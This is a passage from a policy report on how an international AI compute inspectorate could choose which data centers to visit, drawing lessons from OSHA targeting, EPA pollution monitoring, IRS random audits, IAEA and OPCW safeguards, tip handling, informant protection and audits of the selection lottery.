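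The survey also depended on honest answers. OSHA checked a random sample of the reports against employers' injury logs and imposed large fines for false ones. It added some workplaces to the target lists because they had not answered the survey or had reported very few injuries. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, published a criticism that the program, by relying on injury rates, sent inspectors to many firms that were obeying the rules and missed dangerous ones that underreported. The OPCW's scores have the same weakness because they rely on states' own declarations.

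### Whether firms reacted to the threat

The estimate that OSHA could have averted twice as many injuries assumes that a new targeting rule would not change how employers behave at uninspected workplaces. If employers made their workplaces safer because they feared an inspection, moving inspections elsewhere might have caused injuries at the workplaces that were no longer inspected.

Johnson and colleagues tested this by comparing workplaces just above the cutoff for a list with those just below it. In 2008, for example, a workplace went on the primary list if, in 2006, it had at least 11 injuries per 100 full-time workers that led to time off, lighter duties or a transfer. A second cutoff counted only injuries that led to time off. Workplaces just above and just below a cutoff are much alike, but being above the cutoff for the primary list raised the chance of an inspection in that year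 or the next by about 31 percentage points.

The researchers did not find an unusual number of workplaces reporting injury rates just below the cutoff, as they would have if managers had been trying to avoid inspections. To separate the effect of the threat of a visit from the effect of the visit itself, they then looked at workplaces that the lottery had not assigned to inspection. Those above the cutoff did not become safer than those below it. The most precise comparison makes a fall in injuries of more than about 5 percent unlikely.

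Managers could hardly react to targeting they didn't know about, so this evidence doesn't show that targeting provokes no reaction. OSHA did not tell workplaces that they were on a list until an inspector arrived unannounced. It usually changed the cutoffs from year to year, and it applied them to injuries from two years earlier. A state with dozens of declared sites, however, would see every visit and, as the calculations for a responsive cheater showed, could find the neglected sites within a few rounds.

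Because of the same secrecy, the extra 31 percentage points of inspection risk had no measurable deterrent effect for OSHA. The inspections helped only where they took place, which supports the earlier argument for announcing the odds of inspection.

Injuries also differ from treaty violations because employers don't plan them. An employer may neglect safety to save money, but won't move accidents to a factory that inspectors visit less often.

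### A monitoring calendar that anyone could read

In one case, people reacted to official checks when they knew the dates. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) checks whether counties meet national limits on particulate pollution (tiny particles suspended in the air). Measuring every day cost about \$41,000 a year per site, compared with \$21,000 for measuring every sixth day, so the EPA let many sites use the cheaper schedule. It published the calendar of measuring days a year ahead.

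Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to compare particulate pollution on monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 sites that measured it every sixth day. Between 2001 and 2013, pollution was 1.6 percent higher on unmonitored days. The monitoring schedule is the likely cause, since hardly anything else follows a six-day cycle. There was no such gap around sites that measured every day. When a site on the six-day schedule closed, the gap there disappeared, mostly because pollution rose on the days it used to measure.

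An average gap of 1.6 percent is small, similar to the difference in air quality between weekdays and weekends. But the gap was more than 7 percent when a county's pollution in the previous month had been above the annual limit, and close to zero when the air had recently been clean. People cut pollution on measuring days mainly when a bad reading could lead to penalties. An AI inspectorate should expect states to behave similarly. A state may have nothing to hide for nine years and then run a forbidden project in the tenth, so a good average record is weak evidence about that year.

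Zou doubts that factories could have coordinated this by themselves, since they don't usually see the previous month's readings. Local governments do see them, and face penalties if a county exceeds the limits. From 2004 to 2013, they were about 10 percent more likely to issue a public warning, asking residents to drive less and use less energy, on measuring days than on other days. This affected only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, so it probably explains a small part of the gap. Still, it is the closest parallel to a treaty in any of these studies, because a government was helping its own territory pass a check by a higher authority.

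Data center operators could react to notice of an inspection faster than factories could. If they knew the date, they could pause a training run the night before and run ordinary workloads on the chips until the inspectors left.

At sites that measured every third day, the pollution gap was under 0.3 percent and indistinguishable from zero. More frequent checks therefore seem to help, although Zou found some signs of gaming even at those sites. An inspectorate with ten visits for 100 sites can't check often enough for this to work, so it would have to depend on surprise. It could also copy the use of satellites and compare a site's activity during a visit with its activity before and after. If power use falls whenever inspectors arrive and recovers when they leave, that is a reason to raise the site's risk weight. An operator could hide this pattern by running the pointless calculations mentioned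 earlier.

### What people do after an audit

An inspection can make the next one easier to predict. OSHA normally left a workplace off its inspection lists for two years after a full inspection, a period it later extended to three years, so an employer who knew the rule could expect not to be selected from those lists during that time.

Taxpayers may draw a similar conclusion after an audit. Henderson and colleagues, citing Beer and colleagues (2015) and Lederman (2018), report that an audit that finds nothing wrong can make people comply less in later years. Taxpayers might resent the audit, decide that auditors overlook a lot, or assume that another audit is unlikely to come soon. These explanations call for different remedies. The earlier rule that a visit should not change a site's chance in the lottery addresses the last one, provided the operator knows the rule. An inspectorate can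 do less about an operator who has seen inspectors miss something hidden at the site.

Random selection makes the problem worse because it leads to more audits of honest people. In the simulated tax audits described earlier, 53 percent of the returns chosen at random needed a correction of less than \$200, compared with 37 percent of those with the highest predicted underpayment. If an AI agreement were working well, almost every inspection would find no violation, whether the site was chosen at random or by risk.

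### How random audits support tax risk scores

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) nevertheless audits some tax returns at random every year, because its targeting depends on these audits. Henderson and colleagues, whose team included IRS staff, describe how this worked in the early 2020s. The agency's National Research Program grouped taxpayers by income and by the tax credits they claimed, then drew returns at random from each group, about 15,000 a year in total. Auditors checked these returns almost line by line, while ordinary audits looked only at particular issues.

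The IRS used the results to look for new kinds of noncompliance and to estimate how much tax goes unpaid (\$441 billion, by one estimate). It also used them to fit a formula that scores other returns by how likely an audit is to lead to a significant correction. A high score raises a return's chance of an ordinary audit.

The agency fitted this formula to data from all kinds of taxpayers and left out the results of ordinary audits. That protected it from the self-confirming weights that are part of the case for a floor, but it also discarded useful information. Henderson and colleagues found that adding data from targeted audits improved selection, and that a more flexible statistical model did much better than an approximation of the agency's formula.

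Critics objected that random audits burden honest taxpayers and ignore areas where evasion is known to be common. The number of research audits had been falling, and the agency was under pressure to cut it further. Operators and finance ministries would probably raise the same objections to an AI inspectorate's lottery, and ten visits a year would leave little to cut.

Henderson and colleagues designed a combined rule that draws from each risk group with a known probability. Their results suggest that an agency may not need separate programs for targeted and random inspections. With one setting, the rule recovered 3.2 times as much money as purely random selection, but its estimates of average underpayment varied 1.7 times as much from run to run. An inspectorate could accept that trade-off if it mainly wanted to catch violations and needed only a rough idea of how common they were.

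They also tested a rule that favored returns for which the model's predictions were uncertain, hoping to learn more from each audit. It chose more people with very high incomes but recovered no more money than following the predictions. One possible reason is that audits don't reveal misreporting by the rich very accurately, so more audits would not remove the uncertainty. The equivalent for AI might be a military data center where inspectors are allowed to see only a few rooms. The inspectorate may know less about that site than about any other, but repeated visits under the same restrictions would not teach it much.

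In the simulation, every rule began with two years of random audits because each year's results took a year to arrive. That gave the models 1,200 returns to learn from. An AI inspectorate that started the same way would have only 20 visits to learn from, and would have ignored any tips it received during those two years. It would do better to start with risk weights based on judgment and also select some facilities at random.

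### How far the results carry over to AI sites

All these studies drew on far more inspections than an AI agreement would provide. Suppose that 20 percent of targeted visits and 5 percent of lottery visits uncover unregistered chips. The inspectorate would need about 75 visits of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of confirming the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. At five of each per year, that would take 15 years. Pooling visits from several countries would shorten the wait, provided that the inspectorate used the same methods everywhere.

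Serious violations would be even harder to study. If one site in 100 were always in violation and inspectors never missed anything, ten random visits a year would find one violation per decade on average, which is too few to train a useful statistical model. Registry errors and missing chips would be common enough to train a model, but that model would predict carelessness. A state running a secret project at a site has a strong reason to keep the site's paperwork perfect, so such a model might steer inspectors away from it.

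The gains from targeting in Gujarat and at OSHA also depended on conditions at each site changing little. A workplace with many injuries two years ago will probably have many this year, and a dirty plant can't easily pass its pollution to a cleaner one. Some AI violators would be similar, such as a company with one data center and sloppy controls, and inspectors can reasonably expect targeting to catch two or three times as many of their violations as random selection would. A government that can move a project between sites is more like the counties with a monitoring calendar, but it has more to gain from evasion and more time to plan it.

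OSHA's procedure would still be worth copying when several sites have the same risk weight and inspectors can't visit them all, since choosing among them by lottery doesn't lower expected detection. If the inspectorate receives power readings or chip logs from every site, it can then compare visited sites with equally suspicious unvisited ones to learn whether a visit changes how an operator behaves.

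## Deciding who sets the weights and what is disclosed

OSHA could change its targeting without asking the employers it inspected, but an AI inspectorate would answer to the states whose data centers it inspects. Those states would have to agree before the first inspection on who sets the risk weights, what the inspectorate does with a tip, and how much of the selection rule it publishes.

### The dispute over the IAEA's state-level concept

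The IAEA has been arguing with some of its member states about similar questions since 2012. Under its older method, it based inspections on the type of nuclear material at each facility. Inspectors aimed to detect a diversion within one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for spent reactor fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium, according to the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014). Similar plants in different countries therefore got similar inspections.

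Under the newer *state-level concept*, the IAEA plans inspections for each state as a whole. Its analysts work out how a state could get material for a bomb, including through secret plants, and concentrate on the fastest and most sensitive routes. *The Future of IAEA Safeguards* (2020), a collection of papers by Russian and American experts from a project co-led by the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, explains that the number of facilities was growing rapidly and the agency could not spread its work evenly across them. IAEA staff at first called the idea "risk-informed safeguards."

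*Russia's Safeguards Problem* (Hibbs, 2012) describes Russia's attack on the plan at a meeting of the IAEA's Board of Governors in June 2012. Russia worried that judgments based on each state's characteristics would be subjective, and asked for a list of those characteristics. It objected to the use of intelligence from other governments. It wanted the Board, where governments decide, to approve the concept instead of leaving it to the secretariat, the agency's permanent staff. It also complained of double standards, because the agency had let South Korea off in 2005 for failing to report that it had enriched uranium with a laser, but had treated Iran's undeclared work much more severely.

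Most of the people Hibbs asked thought Russia's objections were really political. One suggested motive was fear that the United States would use intelligence-based IAEA findings to justify a military attack. But others also worried about subjective judgments, and Russia kept asking whether third-party information would bias the system, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2014).

In its 2014 reply, the IAEA promised to consider only six factors: the state's agreement with the agency and the inspectors' most recent conclusion; its nuclear industry and technical abilities; the quality of its own material accounting; the inspection methods that would work there; its cooperation; and the agency's past experience in the country. The IAEA said it analyzed routes to a bomb without judging whether a state intended to take one. It said third-party information was a very small part of what it used,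 and acknowledged that some of it had turned out not to be credible. Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer, defended the concept as the next logical step and was dismayed that some states were questioning measures that had been in place since the early 1990s.

The six factors still leave room for judgment. A state that delays inspectors' visas is cooperating badly, but someone has to decide how much that matters. Bytchkov and Cooley noted in *IAEA Safeguards System*, a paper from the Russian-American project, that critics had questioned the objectivity of several factors, including cooperation. Estimates of how quickly a state could develop a missing technology also depended on the team making them. The IAEA kept its plan for each state internal, so even that state could not see it, and no independent party had assessed whether the plans worked.

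The agency has since made its method more uniform. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), analysts now use a standard model of a secret plant for every state. They sort the routes to a bomb by whether they would take up to two years, two to five years, or longer. The IAEA says this lets it "differentiate between States without discrimination." By mid-2025 it had applied the method to 45 states. For almost all of them, the expected number of visits stayed the same or fell, and for a few it rose slightly. Russian experts were among those who helped design the standard model.

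Russia still does not accept the concept. In 2025, *Statement by the Representative of the Russian Federation Mr. Mikhail Kondratenkov* said that Russia was waiting for a comprehensive report that the Board could approve. At the 2026 review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, *Statement by Mr. Mikhail Kondratenkov* called the state-level plans "merely an experiment" until the Board had considered such a report, and said that the IAEA should base its conclusions only on information it was prepared to defend in open debate.

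The number of visits has changed so little that it is probably not the main obstacle. Russia and the agency still disagree about who approves the rule and what evidence the agency may use, and a more uniform method can't settle either question. States joining an AI agreement could avoid part of this dispute by approving the selection rule before inspections begin. They should also define equal treatment, because any targeting violates it if it means the same number of visits per site, whereas an inspectorate can target sites and still treat states equally if it means that the same evidence leads to the same risk weight in every country.

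### A formula, a secretariat or a rival state

States could try to keep politics out of the weights by writing a formula into the agreement. In *Deterrence, technology, and the sensible distribution of arms control verification resources*, Avenhaus and Canty (2011) argue for dividing inspections among states on a formal, quantitative basis, in keeping with the Non-Proliferation Treaty's original emphasis on objectivity. Their analysis uses game theory and focuses on what is needed to deter violations.

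A formula based on deterrence can give states very different numbers of visits. Suppose two states have 50 AI sites each and the inspectorate can make ten visits a year. State X depends on trade, so other countries could punish it severely, and a 5 percent annual chance of inspection at every site is enough to deter it. State Y is harder to punish and needs a 15 percent chance. Deterring both takes an average of 2.5 visits a year in X and 7.5 in Y. Giving every site a 10 percent chance would use more visits than necessary in X and fail to deter Y.

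The calculation is objective, but somebody has to estimate the two thresholds. State Y would surely dispute an estimate that gave it three times as many inspections, and a state that is hard to punish will often have a lot of influence over the negotiations.

States would find it easier to agree on a formula based on things inspectors can count, such as chips, but it could soon go out of date. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that the 1997 chemical weapons rules still largely work because chemical weapons have not fundamentally changed, while AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months. The OPCW has used its interim formula since 2011. A fixed formula would also have trouble with evidence of a kind the negotiators had not foreseen.

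An independent secretariat could revise the weights as evidence came in. Andersson Sundén and colleagues favor a neutral secretariat partly because states would find it harder to dismiss its findings as political, though that depends on its reputation. Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, recalled in an interview that an earlier director general was seen as close to the United States and that this perception was hard to dispel (Gevorgyan 2026, *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure*). The United States also pays about 25 percent of the IAEA's regular budget. An AI secretariat would probably depend on the United States and China for money and technical expertise, so other states might doubt its neutrality too.

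A rival state choosing inspection sites doesn't have to appear neutral. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. If the United States and China chose which of each other's data centers to inspect, each could use its own intelligence without revealing it. But each would be tempted to pick the sites with the most valuable trade secrets instead of the most suspicious ones, and other countries would have to rely on results they could not check.

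An agreement can combine these arrangements. It could fix the floor and the number of visits, let a secretariat set the risk weights by an agreed method, and allow rival states to submit tips. The floor would then limit the damage from a biased secretariat. Suppose one state has half of the 100 sites in the earlier design, which has five lottery visits and five targeted ones. If the secretariat sent every targeted visit to that state, the state would receive an average of 7.5 of the ten visits. If the secretariat protected the state by sending it no targeted visits, the average would fall to 2.5, but each of the state's sites would still have a 5 percent chance of a visit.

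### Where a tip goes

When a tip arrives, the inspectorate can add it to the site's risk weight, or a state can request a challenge inspection.

No state has requested a challenge inspection since the chemical weapons treaty took effect in 1997, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). States have been very reluctant to use the procedure despite having many suspicions. Over the past decade, the OPCW has carried out other kinds of missions concerning the use or threatened use of toxic chemicals in Syria, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. The OPCW describes the challenge procedure as designed for a different political environment.

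Of the OPCW's 193 member states, 51 have not named the points where inspectors would enter the country, and 107 have not provided a record of the radio frequencies that inspectors could use. These gaps could delay an inspection, but they don't explain why nobody has requested one.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame reluctance to accuse a state with a powerful patron. The accuser may also be embarrassed if inspectors find nothing. The IAEA's record supports the idea that these political concerns matter. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* reports that the agency investigates suspected secret sites much more often in states that have accepted an additional protocol, which gives inspectors broader access. Such visits are politically much easier there.

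The right to request an inspection may deter some violations, since a cheater can't be sure that a rival won't use it. But nobody has used it in the almost 30 years it has existed, so a state with a strong patron has little to fear from it.

Governments sometimes publicly pressure inspectors instead. In 2018, Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu complained to the United Nations that the IAEA had not demanded to inspect any new site identified in a secret Iranian archive. The agency's director general, Yukiya Amano, replied that it sent inspectors only when needed and took no information at face value, as the journal Russia in Global Affairs recounts. An inspectorate loses its independence if it inspects wherever a government tells it to, but it will be blamed for refusing when an accusation turns out to be true.

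Adding tips to the risk weights lets the inspectorate respond to them without publicly accusing a site. In the example of 100 sites, flagged sites have a weight of 9. A tip that makes a violation seem three times as likely raises an ordinary site's weight from 1 to 3, which is not enough for a targeted visit. A second, independent tip of the same strength raises it to about 9. The site then joins the flagged group, and its chance of a visit rises from 5 percent to about 50 percent.

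That is still too low if a credible source reports a forbidden training run that will finish in three months. The inspectorate would then need to use a reserve visit or a working challenge procedure. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China could each block a challenge inspection of itself if the Executive Council needed both countries' votes to approve one.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose challenge inspections that start automatically after an anomaly. No one would then have to make an accusation. They leave calibrating the triggers to later work, and false alarms would make that difficult. The earlier test for unusual power use flags 5 percent of compliant sites, so it would start about five challenge inspections a year at compliant data centers.

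To get that down to about one, with the same error margins as before, the inspectorate would have to react only when a satellite estimate of a site's capacity was at least 1.84 times the declared figure. The trigger would then catch only 34 percent of sites whose true capacity was 1.65 times the declared figure, compared with 60 percent under the looser test. It would be better to let moderate anomalies raise the risk weight and reserve automatic challenges for extreme ones. The agreement should also make it hard for governments to suspend a trigger after an alarm, because a violator's patron could use a suspension to protect it.

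### What to publish

If the inspectorate published the whole rule, including every site's current weight, states could check that it treated them equally, but a responsive cheater could look up which sites were least likely to be visited. The weights might also expose other secrets, such as which data centers have military tenants or the most chips. An article in War on the Rocks describes this as a general problem in AI arms control, where each added measure of assurance may reveal strategically valuable information.

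Publishing nothing would hide the neglected sites only briefly, and it would lose the deterrent effect of announcing the odds of inspection. It would also leave compliant states unable to tell whether the inspectorate was biased. The NTI papers list five principles for nuclear inspections: respect for the legal framework, effectiveness, efficiency, non-discrimination and transparency. They add that states can judge whether the agency meets the first four only if it is transparent.

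Publishing only the floor could deter some cheaters without revealing any tips, but states would still not know how the inspectorate chose the targeted visits. A better compromise would be to publish the floor and the method while keeping the current weights secret. The method would state which signals count, how much each can add to a site's weight and how long the effect lasts.

Publishing the weighting method does little harm when the weights are based on signals that a violation causes, such as unexplained power use. It also does little harm when they are based on what could be hidden at a site, if states are willing to reveal how much computing power each site has. Publishing a high weight for military links does more harm, because a cheater can avoid it by using a civilian site.

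Tips are harder to reconcile with openness. In the interview with Gevorgyan, Rauf said that governments supplying intelligence often insist on anonymity and may forbid the agency to share the information with the accused state. But the IAEA said in 2014 that its first step in following up such information is always to contact the state concerned. An AI inspectorate that did this would risk exposing its source and would give the operator time to stop a training run and delete the logs.

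The inspectorate could instead use tips only to decide where to look. The NTI project's co-chairs say that IAEA staff do this, using outside information to plan their work but basing their conclusions on their own findings. If inspectors find 500 unregistered chips, they don't need to defend the tip that sent them there. This would satisfy Russia's 2026 demand, which concerns the evidence for conclusions. It would not answer the older complaint that choosing sites based on foreign intelligence is itself biased, so the inspectorate would also need to limit how much weight it gives any one government's tips.

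### Hiding a tip among random visits

A visit can reveal that somebody has talked. Suppose that a state thinks there is a 1 percent chance that someone has informed on a particular unflagged site this year, and that the inspectorate always follows up tips. If inspectors never visited such sites without a tip, their arrival would prove that there was an informant. Lottery visits provide another explanation. With a floor of $f$, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a visited site had an informant as

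$$\frac{0.01}{0.01+0.99f}$$

The last column of the table shows the chance if a tip only raises the site's selection probability to 50 percent.

| Floor | Chance of an informant if tips always lead to a visit | Chance of an informant if tips lead to a visit half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 2% | 34% | 20% |
| 5% | 17% | 9% |
| 10% | 9% | 5% |

Adding tips to the risk weights therefore protects informants better than always acting on them. But even a 9 percent chance might be enough for a security service to start questioning the staff, so no informant should expect complete safety.

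The timing of a visit can also expose an informant. Suppose the state sees a 1 percent chance that an engineer who traveled abroad in May informed, and inspectors arrive in June. With a 5 percent floor spread evenly over the year, the chance of a lottery visit in June is about 0.4 percent. If the inspectorate always acts on tips within a month, the chance that the engineer informed rises to 71 percent. Spreading follow-up visits evenly over six months lowers that figure to 29 percent, but a short training run might finish in that time.

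Inspectors can also expose a source by walking straight to the right room. Visits prompted by tips and lottery visits would need the same length, notice and route. This makes it harder to follow the earlier suggestion of saving money with short lottery visits, because if those visits were short, a long visit to an unflagged site would be a sign of a tip.

If the inspectorate already has a 5 percent floor for deterrence, that floor provides this cover with no further loss of detection. Otherwise, each percentage point of floor lowers expected detection by four points, as calculated earlier. Raising the floor to 10 percent would give better cover but use all ten inspections, leaving none for following up tips.

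The inspectorate could add decoys instead. If it visited three similar sites in the same week as the site named in the tip, even a state certain that a tip had prompted one of the four visits would have only a one in four chance of guessing which. The decoys would use three of the inspectorate's ten visits, so it should use them only when a source is in serious danger.

### Checking a system in use

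The IAEA evaluates its own work by checking whether the year's plan meets its objectives, whether inspectors carried out all of it, and whether they did so well enough. An AI inspectorate should check the same things, but it could pass all three tests and still choose sites unfairly. Some participants in the NTI project suggested appointing a "safeguards auditor." An AI inspectorate's auditor could examine the secret weights and report to the member states without revealing the weights.

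To check that visits match the stated probabilities, the auditor needs to be able to repeat the lottery. This could work as follows:

1. Before each draw, the inspectorate chooses a long secret number and gives the auditor a sealed copy.
2. A public source, such as a national lottery, then produces another number that nobody could have predicted.
3. A fixed formula combines the two numbers to pick the site.

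The inspectorate chooses its secret number first, so it can't steer the result, and the host state can't predict the result without knowing that number. Afterward, the auditor opens the sealed copy and repeats the calculation.

If the inspectorate published its secret numbers after the visits, anyone could do this check, but they could also see which visits had not come from the lottery. The random visits would then no longer hide the ones prompted by tips. The numbers should therefore stay with the auditor, at least until disclosing them could no longer endanger anyone.

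The auditor can also use the repeated draw to check whether the inspectorate honored the floor. Every site the lottery picked should have been visited within the time allowed. The auditor should separately count postponed visits and visits in which the host kept inspectors out of part of the site. A visit does not count toward the floor if inspectors never entered the site.

The auditor can also compare findings at flagged and unflagged sites. Over ten years, the design with five lottery visits and five targeted ones a year would produce about 55 visits to flagged sites and 45 to unflagged ones. Suppose inspectors found unregistered chips on 11 of the 55 visits and two of the 45. If inspectors were no more likely to find such chips at flagged sites, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in favor of the flags about 2 percent of the time. The auditor could reasonably conclude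 that the flags helped inspectors find unregistered chips, although this would not show that the flags could help them find a secret training run.

Comparing results from flagged sites and lottery sites is misleading if inspectors search harder at the flagged ones. Inspectors could avoid this by starting every visit with the same standard search and recording the results before opening a sealed envelope with any further instructions. At lottery sites, the envelope would call for an extra search chosen at random, so that the operator could not tell whether the site had been flagged. The auditor would compare only the results of the standard searches.

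A state may also complain that it gets too many visits. Suppose it has half of the 100 sites and receives eight of the ten visits in one year. If seven of the ten flagged sites are in that state, it would receive six visits on average under the rule, and eight or more in about 12 percent of years. One such year is therefore weak evidence of bias. But suppose the flags stayed the same and the state received 40 of 50 visits over five years, when the expected number was 30. Chance would produce a total that high less than one time in 1,000, so the auditor should look for a fault or deliberate interference.

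Even if the rule explains the state's share, the flags may be biased. The auditor could remove the names of countries and companies from the evidence and ask a second team to set the weights again. If that team gave the state's sites much lower weights, the complaint would deserve an investigation. This test should work well for power readings and missing chips, but the details of a tip will often reveal which country it concerns.
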